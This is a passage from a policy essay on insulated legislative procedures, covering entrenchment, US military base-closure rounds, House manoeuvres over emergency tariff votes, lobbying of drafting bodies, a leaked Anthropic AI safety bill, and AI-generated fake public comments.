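The law professor Stewart Sterk replied to the essay, as did Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Chemerinsky and Catherine Fisk had argued in an earlier article that a Senate rule binding later Senates makes legislators less accountable and less able to adapt to new circumstances.

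The bicycle example also shows a basic unfairness. In a chamber of 100, 51 members could pass the ban and require 67 votes to repeal it. If 16 of the 51 then lost their seats to opponents of the ban, 65 members would want to repeal it and could not. Posner and Vermeule answer that any constitution frustrates later majorities. But amending the US constitution takes two-thirds of each house and three-quarters of the states, which is far broader agreement than 51 votes. They reply that this objection assumes its conclusion, that only a constitution may bind a later legislature. That may be a fair answer about what the constitution permits, but it does not explain why 51 members should be able to require 67 votes of their successors.

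Later events have also weakened Posner and Vermeule's main example, the Senate's 60-vote requirement for ending a filibuster. Senate rules continue from one Congress to the next unless senators change them as the rules provide, so opponents can filibuster an attempt to abolish the filibuster. Posner and Vermeule pointed out in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed the requirement. In 2013, however, a Democratic majority reinterpreted the rule by a simple majority vote and removed the requirement for most nominations. A Republican majority did the same for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The requirement remains for most bills, probably because senators in both parties expect to need it when they are in the minority.

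Posner and Vermeule call the base-closure process "a weak form of entrenchment". Congress could still repeal it by majority vote, but moving the decision to an outside body made it harder to reverse. Levinson and Sachs (2015) also discuss handing decisions to an agency or an international body as a way to entrench policy.

*Using Statutes To Set Legislative Rules* (Bruhl, 2003) examines a narrower legal puzzle about expedited procedures. These procedures are rules of debate, which each house controls, but they are also statutes, which normally only another statute can change. The practice dates to 1789, when the first law that Congress passed dealt partly with the order of business in each new Congress. The effect of leaving out the clause that recognises each house's right to change the rules is less clear. A house might then need the other house's agreement and the president's signature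 to change how it debates. Bruhl's later article, *If the Judicial Confirmation Process Is Broken, Can a Statute Fix It?*, rejects the objection that such a statute would bind future Senates, but gives much closer attention to the threat to the Senate's independence. Posner and Vermeule have a similar concern.

### What the courts will enforce

A court is unlikely to order either house of Congress to hold a vote that a statute requires. Posner and Vermeule cite a 1982 case, *Metzenbaum v. FERC*, in which a federal appeals court refused to decide whether Congress had violated the special procedures in a law on Alaskan natural gas.

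Courts do intervene when Congress tries to cancel a decision that affects people outside it. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. Immigration officials suspended his deportation, but the law let either house of Congress overrule them, and in 1975 the House did. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held this one-house veto unconstitutional because Congress can change the legal rights of people outside it only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president.

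Congress then rewrote several laws so that disapproving an executive decision required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. One was the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which had originally let the two houses end a presidential emergency without the president's consent. Congress gave up that power in 1985.

*Chadha* helps explain why a promised vote and an automatic closure are protected so differently. Acting alone, the House could suspend the Colombia timetable because it was changing only its own procedure, but it could not have cancelled a base closure, because that would have overturned a decision with legal force outside Congress.

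The Supreme Court gave base closures further protection in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and others had sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which was on the 1991 list, arguing that the Pentagon and the commission had not followed the procedures in the 1990 law. The Court ruled that it could not review their recommendations, because these had no direct effect until the president approved them. It could not review the president's approval on these grounds either, because the law left that choice to the president.

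Four justices reached the same result because they thought Congress had set tight deadlines and made the list all-or-nothing to stop anyone, including judges, from removing individual bases. On either reasoning, the decision kept the list intact, and communities could not get a court to enforce the rules that were supposed to make the commission fair.

### The days that did not count

President Trump imposed tariffs in 2025 by declaring national emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act, any member of Congress can introduce a joint resolution to end an emergency. The committee then has 15 calendar days to report it, and the full house must vote within three more days. The law guarantees a vote in each house, much as fast track does.

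House Republican leaders avoided the vote by changing how days were counted. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which the days until 3 January 2026 would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies behind the February tariffs. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) describes two similar rules, adopted in April and September, that shielded the emergency behind Trump's wider tariffs from such a vote until the end of January 2026.

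Congress protected the National Emergencies Act with a clause that prevents any later law from overriding it without mentioning it by name. Posner and Vermeule give this clause as an example of partial entrenchment. It did not protect the Act here because the House had only changed its own rules and had not passed a law.

The Senate kept to the timetable, voting 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. *Republican-Held Senate Votes Against Trump Administration Trade Policies*, from the metals trade association MSCI, reports that the Senate voted against the Canadian tariffs again that autumn, by 50 to 46, and against tariffs on Brazil, by 52 to 48. None of these resolutions could take effect without House approval.

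On 10 February 2026 Republican leaders asked the House to stop counting days again, this time until 31 July. The proposal failed 214 to 217 when three Republicans joined the Democrats, according to The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump's Tariff Power* (2026). One of the three, Kevin Kiley of California, explained his vote in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026). He said leaders had earlier wanted to stop the count until 31 March but had settled for the end of January after talking to opponents. He said he was surprised when they tried to extend the pause.

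Kiley's speech also helps explain why the tactic worked for so long. Leaders had added the clause to the end of an otherwise normal rule, the kind the House needs to take up other bills. Members of the majority party are expected to support such rules, so a Republican who wanted to keep the promise of a vote on tariffs had to defy the party and hold up its other business.

The day after the proposal failed, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour. Fortune's *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (2026) reports that within minutes Trump warned that Republicans who voted against tariffs would suffer at the next election, including in primaries. Many House Republicans probably preferred not to vote, because it would force them to choose between the president and constituents who disliked the tariffs.

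The vote did not end the tariffs, because the resolution still needed Senate approval and Trump's signature. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* put the chance of overriding his veto at "between zero and nil". Nine days after the vote, the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs, which ended them without any action by Congress.

### The board that was hard to repeal on paper

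The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, included one of the strongest attempts to protect a procedure from later Congresses. It created a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board to limit Medicare spending. If officials forecast that spending per person would grow faster than a target, the board would propose savings, and the health secretary would carry them out unless Congress passed a law with a different plan. If the board proposed nothing, the secretary would write a proposal.

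The law also restricted how Congress could end this process. Members had to introduce a resolution with fixed wording by 1 February 2017, and Congress had to enact it by 15 August that year with the support of three-fifths of the members of each house. Congress missed that deadline but abolished the board in February 2018 as part of a large budget law. The House passed that law by 240 to 186, which was 21 votes short of three-fifths of its members. The restriction did not prevent the repeal, because a later Congress could override it with an ordinary law.

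Neither Obama nor Trump nominated anyone to the board. Medicare spending stayed below the level that would have triggered cuts, so the procedure never saved any money. That probably made repeal easier, because members of Congress were giving up only possible future savings.

### Why a default is harder to undo

A majority of the House can cancel a promised House vote, even if the Senate and the president want it. To stop a base closure, Congress had to pass a new law, which the president could veto. A default that takes effect without a vote is therefore much harder to undo than a promise to hold one.

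A default still holds only if there is enough opposition to repealing it. In 2018, both houses and the president were willing to abolish the Medicare board, and Congress and the president repeatedly agreed to soften the automatic spending cuts of 2011. The base-closure lists were harder to overturn because the president had just approved them and opponents had little time.

The same protection can keep a policy in force after most legislators have turned against it. Trump's emergencies, like the base closures, continued unless Congress enacted a joint resolution to stop them. By February 2026 majorities in both houses had voted against the Canadian tariffs, though on different resolutions, and the tariffs were still in force.

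## Why Congress has refused new base-closure rounds since 2005

The Pentagon asked Congress for a new base-closure round in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time. According to Tilghman, the Pentagon had not asked again by May 2025. The defence spending law for 2019 also barred the Pentagon from using the money to "propose, plan for, or execute" a round, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the Pentagon had not requested one that year.

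A few members wanted another round. In 2017 Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill to revive the process in much the same form. Senator John McCain, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, proposed a version without an independent commission. Neither proposal became law.

### What the closures cost

GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022) compares the early cost estimates with what the Pentagon had spent by September 2020. The table gives these figures in billions of dollars, along with the yearly savings the Pentagon claims.

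| Round | Commission's estimate | Pentagon's estimate | Spent by 2020 | Claimed savings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 1993 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 2005 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 4.0 |
| All rounds | 43.0 | 41.7 | 64.5 | 12.0 |

The total spent includes $0.4 billion that the Pentagon could not assign to a round. The Pentagon spent $22.8 billion more than it had estimated, and the 2005 round accounts for about three-quarters of that excess.

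The earlier rounds cost more than expected largely because of pollution. The Pentagon spent $12.9 billion cleaning up and looking after the sites from the first four rounds, more than those rounds' total overrun of $4.7 billion. The early estimates left out most of this work because nobody can price a cleanup before investigating the site. The Pentagon expects to finish cleaning up the last site from the 1993 round in 2084, and it plans to monitor 889 sites indefinitely. But the law also requires it to clean up its working bases, so it would have faced some of these costs without any closures.

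Construction accounted for most of the 2005 round's cost overrun. Pollution explains little of it, since cleanup and caretaking had cost only $1.5 billion.

### What the closures save

The Pentagon has claimed savings of about $12 billion a year since at least 2010. When GAO asked how it had calculated the figure, officials said they no longer had complete records and could not justify the expense of recalculating it. GAO concluded that the old estimates were probably no longer valid because the costs behind them had changed.

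This makes the figure unreliable but does not show that the closures lost money. If the claimed savings are right, the first four rounds needed less than four years of full savings to cover their costs, and the 2005 round needs about nine. Even if the true savings are half as large, all five rounds together would pay for themselves in about 11 years, so the record supports closing bases much better than it supports the Pentagon's forecasts.

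The savings forecast for the 2005 round was especially poor. The Pentagon predicted net savings of $49 billion over 20 years, which that year's commission called "vastly overestimated". The Associated Press reported that the commission put the error at $30 billion. Much of the dispute concerned military pay. If a closure removed the need for 1,000 soldiers at one base, the Pentagon counted their pay as a saving. But the armed forces were not shrinking to match, so the government would still pay those soldiers to work elsewhere. The commission accepted that the forces might benefit from reassigning them, but this would not reduce the defence budget.

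In 2012 GAO found that 75 of the round's 182 recommendations would probably cost more than they saved over 20 years.

### A reorganisation in a closure list

The earlier rounds were meant to save money and shrink the armed forces after the Cold War. In 2005 the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon expected to bring 70,000 troops home from overseas bases. Its officials told the commission that many recommendations were meant to reorganise the forces and improve their capabilities. Some would take a very long time to pay for themselves, and others never would. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BRAC's Long, Hard Slog* argues that putting related work in one place can make sense even when it saves nothing, but that the price of the 2005 round became a big obstacle to further rounds.

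Under the special procedure used in 2005, Congress could not remove a costly reorganisation from the list without rejecting every closure as well. After the list took effect, the Pentagon added building work that was not in the original plan, and the estimated cost rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion. Lucian Niemeyer, whom President Trump had nominated to run the Pentagon's bases, told senators in 2017 that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee these costs. He said the Pentagon had deliberately used the round to renew its facilities.

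The Pentagon tried to reassure Congress by promising that a new round would focus on savings. It estimated that a round like those of 1993 and 1995 would save about $2 billion a year, and in 2017 it proposed limits on recommendations that would not pay for themselves within 20 years. But in 2018 GAO reported that the Pentagon had rejected a proposal to set measures of success for future rounds and track the results. Members therefore had reason to doubt that they could check whether the promised savings appeared.

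### Trust after the 1995 depot dispute

Congress had lost trust in the process once before, after the Clinton administration arranged to keep much of the McClellan and Kelly depots' work at the same sites when the depots closed. Members could conclude that a state the president needed to win might lose its base but keep the jobs.

In 1997 Congress responded to the Pentagon's request for more rounds by requiring a report on whether they were needed. GAO's *Review of DOD's BRAC Report* records that Congress also barred spending on plans for new rounds until the report arrived. The Pentagon delivered the report in April 1998 and estimated that 23 per cent of its capacity was excess, but Congress still refused the request.

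Congress authorised the 2005 round in 2001, after Clinton had left office, so the depot dispute explains the refusals of the 1990s better than those after 2012. But in both the 1995 and 2005 rounds, the executive branch changed what the package meant in practice, and the up-or-down vote gave Congress no control over those changes. In 1995 the administration softened two closures while carrying them out, and after 2005 the Pentagon expanded its building plans.

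### How much capacity is excess

In 2016 the Pentagon estimated that 22 per cent of its capacity would be more than its planned 2019 forces needed. Its final report (Department of Defense, 2017) repeated that estimate but gave 19 per cent as the main result, because Congress had told the department to use the forces of 2012, when the Army was larger and needed more space. On that basis, the Army had 29 per cent more capacity than it needed, the Air Force 28 per cent and the Navy 6 per cent.

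Both estimates assumed that the Pentagon had the right amount of space for its forces in 1989. Suppose an air force had 1,000 aircraft that year and 2 million square yards of apron for parking them, or 2,000 per aircraft. If it now has 600 aircraft and 1.5 million square yards, it needs only 1.2 million, and the other 300,000 count as excess.

GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2018) criticised this method because bases may have had too much or too little space in 1989, and newer weapons may need different facilities. The bases in the analysis were not a representative sample, and the services did not all apply the method in the same way. The Pentagon also ignored shortages. If one kind of facility had 30 units too many and another had 20 too few, the Pentagon counted an excess of 30 and a shortage of zero. It
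treated shortages as zero in 14 of the 32 categories it examined. Subtracting the shortages from the excess would also be wrong, because spare offices cannot make up for a lack of dry docks.

In 2013 the Pentagon responded to similar criticism by saying that it was only trying to show whether another round was justified. It argued that only a full round could measure the excess capacity at each base fairly, and that naming bases earlier would alarm nearby towns. This led to a deadlock, because Congress wanted better evidence before it would authorise a round and the Pentagon said it needed a round to produce that evidence.

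But the poor method was probably not the main reason Congress refused. The Pentagon had used almost the same method to justify the 2005 round, which went ahead. The auditors had also concluded that the earlier estimates, though flawed, gave a rough indication of excess capacity. The Heritage Foundation's *New Department of Defense Infrastructure Study Would Delay BRAC Until 2021* argued that Congress's request for another study would only prolong the delay.

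The Pentagon's later reports gave no overall percentage of excess capacity. In 2020 it reported that the Army and Air Force had some excess, while the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had too little space. It also explained why totals can mislead. If a base has 14 battalion headquarters, each big enough for 1.2 battalions, it appears to have room for 16.8. But it cannot take even one more, because no building has enough spare room and a battalion's staff must work together.

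A January 2025 Pentagon briefing to Congress showed the same kind of mismatch. The active Army had about 2 million square feet too much of some types of facilities and about 2 million too little of others. These findings weaken the claim that the Pentagon could close a fifth of its bases and simply move the units elsewhere. The Pentagon might still save money by constructing new buildings at one base and closing another, but that would require the upfront spending that worried Congress after 2005.

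### Why members would not authorise another round

BRAC's special rules protect a list of closures, but they do not protect the bill that authorises their use. The same is true of trade promotion authority, and any insulated procedure works only after a legislature has agreed to it.

In 2017 several members of Congress with influence over new rounds explained their views (Gould, *Inhofe*, 2017). Jim Inhofe, the Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for bases, said that rounds cost money in their first three years and that the forces needed to grow. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was open to a narrower round but said the last one had "left a bad taste". Tim Kaine, the senior Democrat on Inhofe's subcommittee, objected that a round makes every community hire lawyers and lobbyists, even those in no danger of losing a base.

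Inhofe's argument about growth fits 2017 better than the earlier refusals, because the Pentagon's published plans in 2016 still had the active Army shrinking from 562,000 soldiers in 2012 to 450,000 in 2019. Kaine's objection applies to any round, because the uncertainty that may have helped members agree to earlier rounds also gives every town with a base a reason to worry, and the Pentagon counted 251 major installations in the United States.

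Members who worried about a base at home may have preferred to talk about cost. But local interests alone cannot explain why Congress agreed to a round in 2001 and refused one from 2012 onwards, because members had bases to protect in both periods. The 2005 round probably made the difference by lowering what they expected to gain from another.

A small change in expectations could turn a member against a new round. Suppose a member thinks a round will bring their district savings worth 3, but carries a one-in-five chance of closing a local base, which would be a loss of 10 to the district. The expected loss is 2, so the district gains 1 on average and the member has reason to vote yes. If the member later expects savings of only 1.5, the district loses 0.5 on average, even though its base is no more likely to close.

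Congress would still accept closures that states request, as a 2018 law shows. The law lets a governor ask the Pentagon to close a base in the state, with the support of local governments and a plan for reusing the land. The savings must exceed the costs within five years, and all such closures together may cost no more than $2 billion. These limits address the overspending in the 2005 round, but the law also lets each state protect its own bases by not asking. The Pentagon said it would not use the law, because a governor's economic priorities would replace its own judgment of military value. By April 2019 no state had applied.

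### What the Pentagon does instead

Without a new round, the Pentagon mainly tries to use less space on its existing bases. Tilghman describes plans to demolish old buildings, move units closer together and build where space is short. The Army and Air Force have policies of matching new construction with demolition or disposal elsewhere. Congress has encouraged this with money for demolition and a trial of up to five consolidation projects, each costing no more than $25 million. These measures avoid a fight over closing whole bases, but they leave the Pentagon paying for the roads, guards and utilities that each base needs.

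The Pentagon is also looking for income from its land. According to CoStar News, the Army is negotiating with developers who want to build data centres on its bases. It would rather receive electricity, buildings or computing power than cash rent. The Independent's *Trump team is considering leasing out part of military base* reports that officials have considered leasing rarely used parts of Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, to help pay for the Golden Dome missile defence system.

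Bennet (2026) reports in *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* that the Pentagon asked Congress in summer 2026 for the power to sell property directly. It currently must dispose of most property through the General Services Administration, which manages federal real estate. The Department of Defense's proposal, *Standing Authority for Conveyance and Leaseback of Real Property*, would require buyers to pay at least fair market value. The Pentagon could rent the property back for up to 50 years and spend the sale proceeds on its facilities or on missiles and other weapons. It could also waive laws that would slow a sale. The power would expire after five years.

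This proposal has almost none of the protections that persuaded members to accept BRAC. The secretary of defense would choose what to sell without published criteria or an independent commission, and would only have to notify Congress's defense committees 14 days before each deal. Congress would have very little time to pass a law stopping a sale. The proposal does not explicitly lift the 1977 restrictions on closing major bases, so it would probably be more useful for selling spare land and buildings than for closing a large base.

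The Pentagon also wants to open a new base. It would be the first built in the United States since the 1980s, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’* (2026).

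## How lobbying moves to whoever drafts the package

A ban on amendments means lobbyists have to act while the package is being drafted, because legislators can't add or remove favours afterwards.

Suppose an exemption in a bill is worth $10 million to a company. Under ordinary rules, if there is an even chance that other members will later strike it out, getting it into a committee's draft is worth only $5 million. If nobody can amend the draft and the package is sure to pass, getting it into the draft is worth the full $10 million. The company's rivals also have more reason to lobby early, provided they can find out what the draft contains.

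The drafting body is much smaller than a legislature. A majority requires 218 votes in a full House and 51 in the Senate, while five of the nine base-closure commissioners could remove a base from the list in 2005. A lobbyist therefore has far fewer people to study, meet and persuade. Commissioners aren't necessarily easier to win over, though, since they need no campaign money and have no district to please.

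### Lobbying before the closure list

Congress adopted the single vote on closures partly so that no state would gain from better lobbying, according to Roll Call's *Who Made Who* (2015). States lobbied anyway. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States wage offensive to keep military bases open* (2004) reports that in May 2004, a year before the Pentagon published its last list, nearly every state had a commission to prevent closures. Illinois had hired two prominent Washington firms.

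Lobbyists first tried to influence the criteria for choosing bases. Government Executive's *Communities hire consultants to battle base closings* (2004) describes how lobbying firms pressed members of Congress, several of whom then sent comments to the Pentagon. Senators from Ohio and New Mexico, for example, wanted the Pentagon to give more credit for research laboratories, which bases in their states had. Rhode Island increased spending on its campaign from $215,000 to $750,000 in three years. Its consultants also worked with the state's utilities regulator to cut the local bases' costs by $1.25 million a year, which improved the case for keeping them.

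The Pentagon's deliberations on the 2005 list were harder to reach because staff had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so lobbyists concentrated on who would sit on the commission that reviewed the list. Roll Call's *Base-Closing Lobbyists* (2005) reports that members of Congress from Ohio and Connecticut sent letters suggesting commissioners. Anthony Principi, who chaired the commission, recalled "a line of governors outside my office" on the day the White House announced it had chosen him, before the Senate had confirmed him.

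Some of the lobbyists had worked for earlier commissions. Principi later joined them. Florida hired him in 2013 and had paid his firm about $300,000 by 2015, according to *Preemptive Strikes* (Scully 2015). He advised acting before the next list came out, because a base the Pentagon names has about an 86 per cent chance of staying on the list.

This spending is weak evidence that lobbying worked. Daniel Else, a base-closure expert at the Congressional Research Service, pointed out in Government Executive's *Lobbyists work base-closing issue; effectiveness unclear* (2005) that local leaders who hire no lobbyists will take the blame if their base appears on the list. They therefore have reason to pay for lobbying even if they doubt it will help.

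### Argument or influence

The 2005 commission rejected the Pentagon's proposals to close Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota and the New London submarine base in Connecticut, among others. Politicians had fought hard for both bases, but the commissioners also had substantial reasons to keep them. They doubted that moving Ellsworth's bombers to Texas would save much, since most of the claimed savings were the pay of people who would stay in the Air Force. They also questioned the forecast savings from closing New London and worried that the Navy could not easily replace a submarine base.

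The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of the Bush administration, likewise argued that the commission rejected the biggest closures because the Pentagon's justifications were weak. The statistical study by Beaulier and colleagues found no political influence on that round, although it covered few major closures. Ellsworth's history is also hard to explain by political favours alone. John Thune won a Senate seat in 2004 after telling South Dakotans that his ties to President Bush would help protect the base, but the Pentagon listed it for closure six months later.

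Lobbyists can also influence a commission by supplying it with arguments. In 1991 the Navy wanted to close its air station on Whidbey Island, near Seattle. According to Potomac News' *Bracing for BRAC*, local leaders and their consultant, a retired admiral, persuaded the commission that the Pentagon's information was wrong. If they were right, the commission reached a better decision because somebody had paid an expert to check the figures. A town that could not afford such a consultant might have lost its base because of a similar mistake.

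Big bases did better than Principi's odds suggest. The commission approved only 21 of the 33 major closures the Pentagon proposed in 2005, or 64 per cent. Big bases usually had defenders with more money and political support, but closing one also involves larger and more disputable forecasts. The commission probably spared most of the other 12 because it found the arguments for keeping them convincing, though some communities had the money to make a much better case than others.

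### The trade advisers who can read the drafts

The law gives US trade negotiators official advisers, so they do not have to wait for lobbyists to approach them. The Trade Act of 1974, which created fast track, also set up advisory committees. One advises the president on overall trade policy, and others cover subjects such as labour and the environment, or particular industries and farm products. Advisers with security clearance can read confidential US proposals while negotiators can still change them.

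Most of these advisers come from business. In 2014 the Washington Post counted 566 advisers, of whom 480, or 85 per cent, came from companies and industry groups. Members of Congress could also read the draft of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but under restrictions that made it hard to get outside advice. The public did not see the official text until November 2015, a month after negotiations ended.

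The law professor Margot Kaminski argued in *The Capture of International Intellectual Property Law through the U.S. Trade Regime* (2014) that this mixture of secrecy and selective access favours the owners of patents and copyrights. She explains how industry could shape an agreement but does not measure the committees' effect, which is hard to do because a government may appoint advisers from the industries it already wants to help.

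Access to confidential texts does not guarantee success. Drug makers wanted the Pacific agreement to give biologic drugs 12 years of market protection, as US law does, but the negotiators settled for eight, or five combined with other measures. The labour committee, which also had access, opposed the agreement, but the Obama administration signed it. The committees probably have their clearest advantage in technical details that few outsiders would notice before the text is final.

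### The bill that Anthropic circulated

AI companies have a similar advantage, because they know more about their systems than the people who write laws about them. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill was an ordinary one that Congress could amend, but it shows how a company can get its wording to legislators before the public sees it.

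The company's general aims were already public. In June it had proposed that governments be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had also said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

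The draft's details were less demanding than those aims suggest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
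- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would check the models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which lawyers call preemption.

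Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer companies the easiest and cheapest audits. Anthropic's draft would also require a court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

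Hashim thought other parts, including the rules on company security and on models that escape containment, were better than those in the rival bill. A drafting body that refused to listen to AI companies could miss such provisions.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the criticism within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption wording to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, and he offered to discuss the other objections. He said the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse but accepted that the government must be able to use the power when it needs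 to.

On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the draft, that its preemption wording was too broad and that he had not read it himself (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). He added that he would have read every word twice and probably published it if it had been a serious attempt to pass a bill, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He also said that in 2024 he had personally written several alternative designs for a California AI bill, SB 1047.

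Most of the objections concerned wording that was not in the June proposals, such as what a court must weigh. Under an insulated procedure, the drafters could have corrected the text if the leak had let critics see it before drafting ended. After that, legislators could only have accepted the flaws or rejected the entire package.

### Machine-written comments

Publishing a draft for comment lets outsiders find such flaws, but it also gives opponents a way to mislead the drafters. In June 2025 the board of southern California's air-quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift sales away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had used an AI-powered advocacy service to send the agency more than 20,000 comments. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency.

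The comments may not have decided the vote. The gas industry and many property owners also opposed the rules, and some of the people named on the comments may well have opposed them too. But the vote was close enough that two members who mistook the campaign for spontaneous public opposition could have changed the result.

Software could fake public comments before modern chatbots existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator in 2017 about internet rules were fake. Many repeated the same text, which made them easier to spot, but language models can word each comment differently. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme,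 which made up more than half of all the comments the government received. Weiss asked people to distinguish the machine-written comments from human ones, and they did no better than chance. He then told the government and withdrew the comments.

Members of a legislature can compare a large volume of letters with what they hear in their districts. The staff of a temporary commission have less to compare it with, and less time. A staff of 15 would need more than a working week to read 20,000 comments at two minutes each. A campaign could therefore do harm even if it fooled nobody, by making it harder to find the few comments that identify a real mistake.

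Drafters can reduce the danger from fake comments by checking a random sample of senders and judging comments on their evidence rather than their number. Requiring proof of identity would stop more of them, but it would also deter employees who want to report a problem at their company anonymously.

### What the safeguards cost

The base-closure process had several defences against lobbying, most of which took time. About four and a half months passed between the draft criteria and the Pentagon's list in the 1991 round, and almost 17 months in the 2005 round. Publishing criteria does not stop lobbying, as the senators' comments in 2004 show, but lobbyists then have to argue for a general rule, which may help other states' bases too.

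Open hearings also slowed the commission. In June 1993 it had to fit in a second set of hearings for bases it might add to the list, and Schlossberg describes that month as "rather hectic". Congress gave the commission more time by making the Pentagon submit its list earlier. The commission had 123 days with the list in 1995, compared with 80 in 1991.

Secrecy and openness can work in sequence. In 2005 the Pentagon closed its deliberations to lobbyists, and the base-closure commission then examined the results in public. This protected the first draft from outside pressure and still gave communities a chance to correct it. The trade system is worse in one respect, because it keeps texts from the public while showing them to selected interests. Negotiators need some secrecy, since a foreign government that knew their final offer would have no reason to accept less. But they could give more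 public-interest groups the confidential access that those selected interests have.

Certified data and outside audits make it harder to win by inventing figures, but the auditors must understand the subject and not depend on the body they are checking. The Pentagon objected when the base-closure commission began to build such expertise, and Congress limited the commission to 15 staff in 1992 and 1994, the years between rounds. The limit kept the commission from becoming a rival to the Pentagon but made it more dependent on other people's numbers. Evaluators whom AI companies choose and pay would have a similar weakness.

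Rules against conflicts of interest can exclude useful people. In 2010 the Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from federal advisory committees. Several lobbyists who wanted to serve on the trade committees sued, and in 2014 the administration let lobbyists return as long as they openly represented a company or group. A ban on lobbying for some years after serving on a commission would be easier to defend, because it would not bar experts from serving. It would have limited how freely Principi could sell his experience, though it might have discouraged some good candidates.

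A rival draft limits the drafter's power more directly. In the earlier example of a safety rule, the drafter could get 8 although the median member wanted 4. If members could also vote for a rival draft set at 5, the drafter would have to offer 5 or less to win. Rival drafts also help outsiders see what a draft leaves out, as the FRONTIER Act did when critics compared it with Anthropic's bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act in June, months before Anthropic's bill leaked. But two drafts can split a majority that would have accepted either one, which an insulated procedure is supposed to prevent.

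## What is lost in deliberation and democratic consent

Lobbyists can still reach the drafters of an insulated package, but most legislators can only react to the finished text. The public may therefore lose the information that amendments would have brought, representation for the people who bear the costs, accountability for the result, and the consent of the losers.

### Four losses

Amendments let a legislature use what its members know. If each person who studies a draft has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing a serious mistake in it, the chance that at least one of five drafters notices is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 legislators, it is 88 per cent. But noticing a mistake helps only if somebody can correct it. In 2005 the base-closure commission warned that the Pentagon had vastly overestimated its savings, yet members of Congress could not respond by striking out the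 most wasteful recommendations.

The people a package will burden may also have nobody to speak for them while drafters are writing it. Majone's *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014) gives an example from the euro crisis, when Ireland was borrowing from its European partners and the International Monetary Fund. In 2011 the German parliament's finance committee discussed a 40-page document on Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament had seen it. German legislators had reason to want the document because their country was sharing the financial risk, but Irish voters had not elected them. Legislators can take neglected interests into account by amending a package, as the US Senate did in 2025 when it removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

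Voters can hold officials accountable for a decision only if they know who made it. The commission estimated that the 2005 base closures would cost $21 billion, but they cost more than $35 billion. Each participant could blame the others, because the Pentagon had proposed the list, the commission had changed it, the president had approved it, and members of Congress had voted only on whether to stop it.

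Losers consent to a decision when they accept it as binding even though they still think it is wrong. They are probably more willing to do so if somebody argued their case and had a chance of winning. In France, many opponents of the 2023 pension reform resented that deputies never voted on the bill itself.

### The case against insulation

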